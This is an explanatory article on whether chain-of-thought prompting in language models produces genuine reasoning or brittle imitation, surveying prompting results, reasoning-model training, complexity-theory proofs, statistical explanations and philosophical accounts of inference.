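# Whether chain-of-thought prompting produces genuine reasoning or brittle imitation of training patterns

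## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what is in dispute?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it gives a final answer. The method dates from 2022 and raised scores on arithmetic word problems so sharply that AI companies now train models to write such steps without being asked. Researchers still disagree about whether the steps are reasoning carried out in writing. Those who doubt it think the model imitates the look of worked solutions in its training data, and they expect the imitation to fail when a problem differs enough from that data.

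### One token at a time

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To produce a whole reply, a program repeatedly picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Sebastian Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* shows one round of this loop. The text the user supplies at the start is called the prompt. When the model produces its 200th token, its input is the prompt plus the 199 tokens it has already written.

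What a model writes early in a reply can affect what it writes later. If Q is the question and A the answer, a model that answers immediately draws A from the probabilities P(A | Q). If it first writes steps s₁ to sₖ, it draws A from P(A | Q, s₁, …, sₖ). The model is the same in both cases, and only the text before the answer differs.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? Answering directly, the model incorrectly gave 27. When it wrote out the steps, it subtracted first (23 − 20 = 3), then added to get the right answer (3 + 6 = 9). Because it had already written the 3, it only had to do a one-digit sum to produce the final number.

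### Two prompts from 2022

People had trained language models on written-out solutions before, but good solutions are expensive to collect in bulk. Wei and colleagues at Google did no training. They started from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the real question. Normally each example is just a question and its answer. They added a short worked solution to each of eight examples and changed nothing else.

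The main result came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 17.9% of the problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. This narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its solutions. The benefit of worked examples depended heavily on model size. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM did slightly worse with them (4.1% against 4.9%), and Wei and colleagues saw small models write fluent steps that made no sense. The benefit also depended on the problems having several steps, and on a set of one-step problems the largest PaLM scored 94.1% either way.

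Four months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simpler version that replaced the examples with one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step." Once the model had written its steps, a second prompt similar to "Therefore, the answer is" elicited a number. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples still scored higher (93.0% and 48.7%), and the added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

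The later result matters for the dispute because "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic and no procedure for the model to copy, whereas eight worked examples might supply one. Whatever the model does after reading the phrase must therefore come from its training. Kojima and colleagues took this as a hint that the models had broad abilities nobody had yet drawn out. But the scores are also consistent with a sceptic's reading, that the phrase calls up the kind of text that tends to follow it, namely worked solutions.

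Wei and colleagues also left open whether the network is actually "reasoning", although their paper's title says that the prompts elicit reasoning. They wrote that a chain of thought emulates the way people think through a problem.

### From prompting to reasoning models

For about two years, models mostly produced a chain of thought when a user asked for one. Then developers began training models to produce one. This involves two distinct kinds of training, both of which start with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection.

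In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect examples of the output they want and adjust the model to make similar output more probable. For example, they might train a model on several thousand written-out solutions to maths problems.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and the training makes the successful ones more probable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clean example. As DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A fixed rule then checked the final answer, with a further reward for putting the working between the right tags. The training compared each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

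A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the tags), each right attempt gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training pushes the model towards the right attempts and away from the wrong ones. The reward does not depend on whether the steps are sound. During this training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

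A model given this further training, so that it writes long chains of thought unprompted, is called a reasoning model. The first prominent one was o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 averaged 74% on the same AIME exams, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. By then the best models did so well on GSM8K that OpenAI no longer found it useful for telling them apart. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a more polished counterpart to R1-Zero. R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL when training R1: first SFT on some examples of readable working, then RL, then more SFT, then more RL. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reasoning models have become mainstream since January 2025.

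Much of the argument about CoT rests on experiments with prompted models, and the results may not hold for reasoning models. Even the original CoT prompt affects the two kinds of model differently. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to eight models, 25 times under each condition, and compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. Among the non-reasoning models, the average gain reached 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. Steps may still help a reasoning model, but it already writes them without being asked, so the request adds little. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises users to leave it out.

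The difference in training matters more for the dispute than the difference in prompting. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human solutions trains a model to resemble them, while reinforcement learning (RL) on final answers rewards it for being right. With RL, a model could in principle develop methods that no example contained, or produce text that helps it score but means very little. When a small model trained only on examples fails outside them, the failure is therefore mainly evidence about that kind of training. Likewise, a large reasoning model's success is weak evidence of what a prompt did for PaLM in 2022. Outsiders can't easily check the leading models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not show users the raw chains.

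### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

The claim that chain-of-thought prompting produces imitation is a prediction about what happens when problems differ from the model's training distribution. The training distribution is the range of problems and texts from which the model's training data came, along with how often each kind appears. If a model learned addition only from sums of two three-digit numbers, with every digit equally common, then those sums, in those proportions, are its training distribution.

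A distribution shift is any difference between the training problems and the test problems. A test made up mostly of sums with a 9 in every column would be a shift for this model, even though each sum might have appeared in training. A problem is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it lies entirely outside the training distribution in some stated respect. For this model, a sum of two five-digit numbers is OOD in length. The respect has to be stated because the sum is still addition in the same notation.

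"Out-of-domain" can mean unlike the examples in the prompt or unlike the training data. Wei and colleagues used it in the first sense. They gave their models worked examples of joining the last letters of two-word names ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"), then tested them on names of three and four words. The largest PaLM model got about 99% of the two-word names right, 95% of the three-word names and 63% of the four-word names. This is a fair test of whether the model can go beyond the examples in its prompt, but it doesn't show what PaLM's training data contained.

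The same difficulty affects most tests of large models, because their training data are enormous and usually secret. One way to avoid it is to train a small model from scratch on data that the experimenter controls completely. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, so they know exactly what was unfamiliar to the model. But the model is tiny and has never seen ordinary language, so applying the finding to the systems people use requires a separate argument.

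### Three questions under one name

The debate over whether chain-of-thought prompting produces genuine reasoning mixes at least three questions, and people often offer evidence on one as though it answered another.

Few people dispute that a chain of thought improves answers on many tasks, but there is some disagreement about how widely it helps. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller gains on other tasks.

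The word "brittle" refers to the possibility that the ability doesn't carry over to unfamiliar problems. A model might do very well on problems that resemble its training data but fail on slightly different ones. An ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal this if its problems also resemble the training data. Whether the ability carries over may well depend on the model, its training and the kind of unfamiliarity.

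Researchers disagree about whether the written steps produce the answer. A chain of thought can read like a sound argument even if the model reached its answer another way. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer, and reading the chain can't establish it. Wei and colleagues examined 50 correct GSM8K answers from Google's LaMDA model and found the logic and arithmetic sound in nearly all of them, but this doesn't show that the answers depended on the written steps. Testing that requires altering or removing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

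These two questions can have different answers for the same model. The model that learned only three-digit sums might depend on every carry it writes down and still fail at five digits. Another model might handle problems quite unlike anything in its training while its chain of thought misdescribes how it did so. Calling both models "not reasoning" uses one phrase for two different faults, brittleness in the first and unfaithful text in the second.

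Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue on theoretical grounds that CoT only constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning. Based on experiments with small models, Zhao and colleagues call CoT reasoning "a brittle mirage" that vanishes beyond the training distribution. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, grants that reasoning models work but suspects that they do something closer to "approximate retrieval" from training data, with the intermediate text aiding the retrieval, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. William Merrill, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, makes the narrower point that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful. By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons as a human would, and dismisses some well-known negative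 results as a quirk of obsolete models.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has a position that is harder to classify. According to Quanta Magazine, she says that chain-of-thought prompting works, that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed without loss. All three claims could be true, and none of them establishes how far the models' ability extends. On that question, the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that failures in smaller, open models may not always carry over to the newest ones.

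## Why does writing out steps improve answers?

Researchers have two main explanations for why written steps help. The first is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation before each token, so writing steps lets it do more computation before it answers. The second is that a model can often learn single steps more easily than the whole route from question to answer. Both can be true, and each covers cases that the other doesn't.

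### A fixed number of layers

The language models in this debate are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with information from the lists of earlier tokens. A small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the probabilities for the next token.

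A transformer layer processes all the tokens at once, so the model is very good at work that splits into independent parts. But each layer can only use what the layer below it produced. A model with 40 layers can therefore do at most 40 rounds of work that each depend on the one before, however long the question is, before it produces a token.

Suppose Ann, Bob, Cal, Dee and Eve sit in seats 1 to 5, in that order, and then swap places four times. Who ends up in seat 4? A model that writes out the seating after every swap produces something like this:

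| Seats that swap | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 | Seat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Bob | Ann | Cal | Dee | Eve |
| 2 and 5 | Bob | Eve | Cal | Dee | Ann |
| 1 and 3 | Cal | Eve | Bob | Dee | Ann |
| 4 and 5 | Cal | Eve | Bob | Ann | Dee |

The model only has to copy the previous row with two names exchanged, which takes as little work for the thousandth swap as for the first. Each written row also becomes input, so the first layer can use a result from the last layer on the next pass.

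A model that must answer immediately has to work through all the swaps within its layers. It can't just count them, because their order matters. (With a light switch, it would only need to know whether the number of flips was odd, and a transformer can count flips in parallel.) The model can save time by working out the joint effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

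### What theorists have proved

To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable (polynomial) size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The class NC¹ lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does in the shortcut for swaps. Nearly all complexity theorists believe NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still describes the larger classes transformers reach with a chain of thought as "believed" to be more powerful.

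Tracking swaps among five people is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that a fixed-depth circuit for it would give one for every other problem in the class. If, as researchers believe, fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size can't solve every problem in NC¹, then no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can track arbitrarily long lists of swaps in one pass.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar limit for two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number so that every number fits in one token. (Modulo 7, 5 × 4 is 6, because 20 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6.) They also assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under these assumptions,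 and if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a model with any fixed number of layers fails at some input length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in that length.

A model of fixed depth and width can evaluate expressions and solve equations if it writes out the steps. Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer that evaluates expressions by carrying out one operation at a time and copying the rest, and a four-layer one that solves equations by eliminating one variable per step. They extended the result to dynamic programming, which fills in a table of small results and uses earlier entries to compute later ones. In that proof, the model passes forward lists of numbers instead of words from a vocabulary, which makes it less like an ordinary chatbot.

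How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can solve when the number of steps grows at different rates with the input length n:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory (an amount proportional to log n) |
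| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed set of states can solve in one reading, including swap tracking |
| About n² | Some further problems, such as whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For five people, the fixed set of states is the 120 possible seatings. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. So short a chain can be expected to help little, because if each step is a yes or a no, log₂ n steps allow only n different chains, and a parallel circuit can try all of them at once. The positive results in the table assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

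Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed that the numbers inside the network have a fixed precision, as they do in real hardware. Under this assumption, a model without written steps fails even the light switch problem once the list of flips is long enough. With T steps, the model can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. To write the next token, the model looks up the two gate outputs it needs and combines them. According to Li and colleagues, replacing the steps with dots did not help in Wei and colleagues' experiments because a string of dots stores none of these values.

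The proof stores the circuit's wiring diagram in the numbers that mark each token's position, and those numbers are different for every input length. The theorem therefore guarantees that a suitable network exists, but it does so by writing the program into the network in advance, whereas training has to find such a network.

### From possible to learned

Small transformers can learn such programs from worked examples. Feng and colleagues trained models on a million examples of each task, either with all the steps or with the answers alone. Three-layer models trained with steps were nearly perfect on all four tasks, even though solving a system of five equations took roughly 500 tokens of correct working. Models trained on answers alone mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers. On arithmetic, models trained with steps stayed above 95% accuracy even when 30% of the training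 data had a missing step and a wrong token.

A model trained on steps also gets far more information about the task, so its advantage in this comparison might have nothing to do with extra computation. Li and colleagues tested this on a version of the seating problem with arbitrary rearrangements of five items. In one condition, the model learned to write the intermediate arrangements and then read them back. In another, it had the same arrangements as training targets, one for each position in the question, but could not use its own outputs as input. Only the models that could read their steps did well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing among five items. On modular addition, which a transformer can do in parallel, shallow models did well at moderate lengths without reading anything back.

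These results show that a model can use written steps for real computation, and that a small model can learn to do so when trained on correct steps for a single task. They don't show that a large model trained on internet text uses its steps this way. Feng and colleagues don't explain how a prompt triggers a chain of thought or when the learned procedure carries over to new problems. In their one test of the second question, a model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on slightly longer ones, with 16 to 18.

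The theorems support the inference that if a large model reliably solves long, randomly generated problems that require more sequential steps than its layers can perform, it must have used its written tokens for some of the computation, though not necessarily in the way a reader would assume. Intermediate results also don't have to be words. A looped transformer passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times, with no text in between. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a model can perform every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

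The computational explanation is weaker for the results that made chain-of-thought prompting famous. A grade-school word problem needs only a handful of operations, and PaLM had many more layers than that, so in principle it could have calculated the cafeteria's nine apples in one pass. It failed, which suggests it had never learned the one-pass calculation. The explanation therefore has to include what models learn from their training data.

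### Facts that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose that writing out steps helps because training data are local, meaning that each document covers a few closely related things. A Wikipedia page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages mention France and the climate of its capital together. A model asked for the climate of France's capital therefore has few relevant examples to draw on if it answers directly. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can rely on the links between France and Paris and between Paris and its climate, both of which appeared many times in its training data.

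In terms of probability, let A be the known fact, C the one to predict and B the link between them. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B.

The model may estimate the left-hand side poorly and both terms on the right well. Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the links reduces bias in a simple case where the variables form a chain, the training data show only neighbouring pairs, and the training objective pulls every estimate slightly towards a uniform distribution. For two variables that never appeared together, the direct estimate is then uniform, while the estimate through the links is a blend of the true distribution and the uniform one. For example, if the true probability of a yes is 0.9, the direct estimate is 0.5. If the blend gives 70% of the weight to the truth, the step-by-step estimate is 0.78.

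They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 on/off variables, in which each variable depends on a few others. Each training text listed the values in one small neighbourhood, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. When the models had to predict one member of such a pair from the other, they did much better if they first wrote out values for other variables. The models chose these variables themselves and did about as well as when they were given an ideal set. Writing out irrelevant variables didn't help, even though it also used extra tokens, so extra tokens alone can't explain the gain.

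Writing out steps stopped helping when the training data changed. When each text listed nearly all the variables, answering directly worked just as well. When the neighbourhoods grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the models never learned reliable links and fell back on how common each value was overall. Direct answers were already almost perfect for related pairs that had appeared together in training. To match a model that trained on local data and wrote out its steps, a model that answered directly needed over three times as much training, even though its texts were nearly complete and included the pairs in question.

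Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Every link is a statistical association from the training data, as a sceptic would expect, yet the conclusion appears in none of the training texts. The result also implies that the method should fail where the training data contain no reliable links. However, the experiment is far removed from ordinary language. Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten sampled chains for each estimate because a single chain was noisy, and their worlds contain only on-or-off variables and no abstract principles.

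### What worked examples add

Nobody taught the model in the France example to write steps, but developers often do teach this by training a model on worked solutions. Recent theory quantifies how much the steps help a learner. Suppose the learner has narrowed a task down to two procedures, whose answers differ on one question in 100 but whose steps differ on half of all questions. It needs about 100 examples to tell the procedures apart if it sees only the answers, but about two if it also sees the steps.

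Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this into a general measure. Let H be the set of procedures that the learner is considering, and take those that get more than a share ε of answers wrong. For each, compute −log P, where P is the probability that its steps and answer both match the correct ones on a random question. The smallest of these values is the CoT information, I(ε). To have a chance of at least 1 − δ of ruling out all the bad procedures, a learner needs at most about

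(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

worked examples. With answers alone, ε takes the place of I(ε) in the formula. The ratio I(ε)/ε is therefore roughly how many answer-only examples one worked example is worth. In a simulation with a simple rule that generates one bit at a time, worked examples reduced the number needed about fivefold. In another, the learner had to decide whether strings fitted a pattern, and the worked examples showed the internal states of a machine that recognises the pattern. There the saving was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold.

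Steps can also do harm. If the worked examples follow a procedure the learner can't represent, training on them may fail even when training on the answers alone would have worked. The guarantee covers only new questions from the same distribution as the training examples, and Altabaa and colleagues list out-of-distribution problems among the open questions.

A similar issue arises when a model learns from examples in a prompt, although its parameters stay fixed. In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) analyse a method that learns each step separately from the examples and then joins the steps together. They prove that a transformer can carry out this method while reading a prompt, and that the whole task is then only as hard to learn as its hardest step. Their main example is sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a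 few secret positions contain an odd number of 1s. Without steps, the same method cannot learn this from any number of examples, though other methods might. When Yang and colleagues gave large language models new arithmetic tasks, accuracy rose as the hardest step became easier, regardless of the task's overall difficulty.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, treat the prompt as evidence about which task the user has in mind. In one example, the hidden task is to double a country's dialling code. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 162 for Japan, whose code is 81, when the examples in the prompt included the code, but it failed when they gave only inputs and answers. In their model, the error from uncertainty about the task shrinks exponentially as the prompt includes more examples. More examples don't reduce the rest of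 the error, which comes from imperfect training. Worked examples are at least as good as plain ones on average, but they can be worse on a particular task if the steps contain too little information.

In Hu and colleagues' theory, the prompt helps the model pick out a task from the range covered in training, whereas in Yang and colleagues' theory, the model can learn a new task from the prompt, provided each step is simple enough. Hu and colleagues' theory is closer to what a sceptic would say about prompting, but its assumptions may not hold for commercial models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found that GPT-3.5 violates a condition this Bayesian theory would require. Roughly, the condition is that reordering the examples should not change the answer much.

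### Where the prompt helps

If steps mainly add serial computation, they should help most with calculation and least with questions that need little of it. The review by Sprague and colleagues, which covers models up to 2024, broadly fits this prediction. Across 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers, a chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all the other categories together, the average was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. Even this small difference overstates the benefit of the method, because writing steps uses more computation than the direct answers were allowed.

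On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Several apparent exceptions in other categories also involved calculation. For instance, one test of spatial reasoning mostly requires counting steps.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Most of the benefit came from carrying it out, as the computational explanation predicts. But models did better still when they wrote the plan and passed it to a conventional solver program, so writing out the steps improved their calculation without making it fully reliable.

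The idea that written steps help by linking separate facts fits less well with results on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require several linked facts. Chain of thought brought no overall improvement there, which suggests that having several links in a question isn't enough to make written steps useful. This doesn't refute Prystawski and colleagues, because nobody checked which of those facts had appeared together in the models' training data.

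The small effects that Meincke and colleagues measured for reasoning models show how much it helps to ask for step-by-step thinking, but reveal almost nothing about the steps themselves. Comparing models that do and don't write steps is more informative. Altabaa and colleagues gave three short problems to two versions of ChatGPT 5, one that answers at once and one that reasons first. In one problem, a forest starts with 1,000 trees, and each year loggers cut down half of them and conservationists then plant 100. The model must work out how many trees remain after two years. Although this takes only two steps, from 1,000 trees to 600 and then to 400, the version that answered at once got it wrong, along with the other two problems. The version that reasoned first got all three right. Three chosen problems can't show how large the gain is in general, and the two versions may differ in other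 ways.

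## Is chain of thought only a constraint to imitate the form of reasoning?

Shao and Cheng answer yes in their June 2025 paper, but they report no experiment. The paper's only table, which contrasts a true reasoner with a language model using CoT, has the word "Hypothetical" in its title. Their case therefore depends on argument alone, and their conclusion doesn't follow from their premises, although it could still be true of particular models.

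### The argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Language models learn to predict the next token. This resembles behavioural cloning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations.
2. A phrase such as "Let's think step by step" makes a model more likely to produce the kind of text that goes with such phrases in its training data, namely explanations in several steps.
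3. The model then has to write intermediate text, and this text becomes part of the input from which it produces the answer.
4. Splitting up the task steers the model towards text that resembles correct solutions. Learned surface correlations do the steering, "not necessarily" a logical breakdown of the problem.

Shao and Cheng conclude that chain-of-thought steps imitate familiar patterns and that the model doesn't work with abstract symbols or build new lines of inference.

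Few researchers would dispute the first three steps. The third is the same change in conditional probability that people on the other side use to explain why CoT works. The argument depends on the fourth step, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, because anyone who thinks a model reasons will deny that its steps come from surface correlations. The fourth step is also weaker than the conclusion, since "not necessarily" allows for a logical breakdown, whereas the paper's abstract states without qualification that CoT does not elicit genuine reasoning.

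The fourth step is supported mainly by the first, that the model learned by predicting text. Shao and Cheng compare the model to a robot arm that copies a human welder's movements without understanding metallurgy. But many human welders know little metallurgy, and the practical question is whether the arm can weld a joint it has never seen. The first step is also incomplete for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not the working resembles anything in the training text. Shao and Cheng don't discuss that kind of training.

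### Three ways to add

Can a program learn a procedure by imitation? Suppose three programs learn addition from worked examples of adding two three-digit numbers, and training rewards each for reproducing the working exactly.

The lookup adder stores every sum it has seen, along with the working, which is feasible because there are only 810,000 possible sums. The template adder stores solutions with blanks in place of the digits, one for each of the eight patterns of carries (each of the three columns either carries or doesn't). For a new sum, it picks the template that looks closest and fills in the blanks. The carrying adder works from right to left until it runs out of columns. In each column, it adds the two digits and any carry, writes the last digit of the total, and carries a 1 to the left if the total is ten or more.

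All three write the same steps for the familiar sum 347 + 285: 7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, write 3 and carry 1; 3 + 2 + 1 = 6; the answer is 632. We can't distinguish them by their text or their training score.

Now suppose that no sum in training carried in all three columns, and the test is 567 + 478. The lookup adder has no entry for it. The template adder picks the template with carries in the two right-hand columns, but it writes 045 instead of 1045 because that template has room for only one digit on the left. The carrying adder answers correctly, and it would also add fifty-digit numbers correctly.

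All three programs learned by imitation, but only one learned a procedure, so learning by imitation neither rules out learning a procedure nor guarantees it. One reason to expect a program to learn carrying is that it needs only 200 stored facts (100 pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry), while a full lookup table needs 810,000. But training doesn't always find the most compact solution, so resolving the dispute requires experiments.

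The carrying adder also recalls 7 + 5 from memory, as most adults do. Evidence that a model recalls familiar patterns within a step therefore doesn't show whether the steps together form a procedure.

Shao and Cheng accept that a model might add three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying steps it has seen, but expect it to fail in a radically different symbol system because it can't derive the rules from first principles. This test is too strict because notation is a convention. Someone who had never seen Roman numerals would also need to be told that X means ten. It would be fairer to explain the new notation to the model, or to change a single rule such as the number base, and researchers have tried this with large models.

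### Five criteria for true reasoning

Shao and Cheng define true reasoning by five characteristics. The table gives each one with what a model's behaviour can reveal about it.

| Criterion | What behaviour can show | What behaviour leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity and compositionality: combining known concepts and rules in new ways | Whether the model solves combinations that were absent from its training | How it represents the parts |
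| Abstract manipulation: working with variables and symbols regardless of surface form | Whether its answers survive a change of names | Whether anything inside it acts as a variable |
| Causal understanding: inferring causes and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise | Whether it predicts the effects of changes in an invented system | Whether it uses a causal model or remembered text about similar cases |
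| Logical consistency and soundness: keeping to logical principles and correcting inconsistencies | Whether it contradicts itself and finds planted errors | Whether the check it writes is what led to the correction |
| Robust generalization: applying principles to problems with a different structure | Whether accuracy holds on such problems, provided the tester knows the training data | Why accuracy holds |

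Systematicity and robust generalization mostly concern a model's behaviour. Abstract manipulation most clearly requires examining the model's internals, because it concerns how the model produces its answers. Causal understanding and logical consistency fall in between.

A program's behaviour can still rule out many explanations of how it works. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ sums of two 20-digit numbers, so a program that gets a large random sample of them right isn't using a lookup table. It could in principle be using a template for each pattern of carries, since 20 columns have only about a million patterns. With 100 columns there are about 10³⁰ patterns, so a fixed stock of templates is as implausible as a lookup table.

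Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, turns the idea of surviving a change of names into a measurement. Take a prompt x and a change t that preserves its logic. If κ(· | x) stands for the model's probabilities for the next token after x, then the requirement is

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε.

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of tokens. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 before the renaming and 0.7 after it, and otherwise answers "no", the distance is 0.2. A second measure, δ, covers rules of inference. When a conclusion follows from a rule, the model should give it a probability of at least 1 − δ. A perfectly consistent model would have an ε and δ of zero.

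Højer is still sceptical and thinks even good scores would show only that the model is stable. Højer argues that a language model is a Markov process, meaning its next output depends only on the text currently in its window, and that nothing in its training enforces logic. But the carrying adder would also be a Markov process if it wrote its working one token at a time from a window of limited size. The description fits both good and bad reasoners, so it can't distinguish them. Training can also produce a rule without enforcing it, as it did with the carrying adder.

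That adder also shows that a system can fail some of the five criteria without merely imitating the form of reasoning. It generalizes perfectly within addition, but it can't reason about causes or detect inconsistencies, so it falls short of true reasoning as Shao and Cheng define it. It still isn't an imitator, because it runs a real procedure even though it has none of the other abilities on the list.

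### Stricter and looser standards

Philosophers have long argued about what makes a move from one thought to another an inference, such as the move from "it rained last night" to "the ground is wet". In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out three accounts, which lead to quite different conclusions about whether a machine that writes good reasoning steps is making inferences.

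Paul Boghossian gives the most demanding account, on which a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it. This condition is supposed to explain why we can hold people responsible for reasoning badly. One of Shao and Cheng's complaints, that a model doesn't necessarily understand why its steps are logical, resembles this condition more than it resembles any of their five criteria. On Boghossian's account, the carrying adder doesn't infer anything. Whether a language model could satisfy the condition depends on what "taking" involves, and Boghossian denies that taking requires thoughts about one's own thoughts.

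Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think this asks too much of ordinary inference, which is often fast and unconscious. For them, a transition between two mental states is an inference if the states have a sentence-like structure, a rule built into the system applies to that structure, and nothing else intervenes to cause the transition. To count as built in, the rule must describe what the system would do if it made no slips, even if in practice it slips most of the time. A system could also behave in line with a rule that isn't built into it. On this account, test scores alone can therefore neither establish nor rule out inference.

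Cameron Buckner sets the least demanding standard for inference. He counts judging a new situation by its similarity to past ones as a basic kind of inference. For example, some lions in the Selous game reserve have learned that a giraffe, normally too dangerous to attack, is safe prey when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. If Buckner is right, the fact that a model only matches patterns doesn't show that it isn't inferring, though it may still be a reason to expect errors.

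Gottlieb and colleagues argue that, on all three accounts, a system that makes bad inferences is at least nearly always capable of inference. A teacher who marks a student's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Shao and Cheng's table lists "plausible nonsense" as the typical error of an imitator, but nonsense in a chain of thought may reflect either poor reasoning or none, and we need further evidence to tell which.

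Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they think only by association. They distinguish inference from association by what can change the transition from one thought to the next. A reason can change an inference, but an association responds only to non-rational interventions, such as repeated exposure to a different pairing. They hold that language models' transitions respond only to such interventions. But models often revise an answer when a user points out a missed premise, so the verdict depends on whether this counts as responding to the reason or merely to the words. Gottlieb and colleagues also caution against inferring reasoning from ability alone. Human vision depends on inferences in the early visual system, but we don't say that a person infers whenever they see something.

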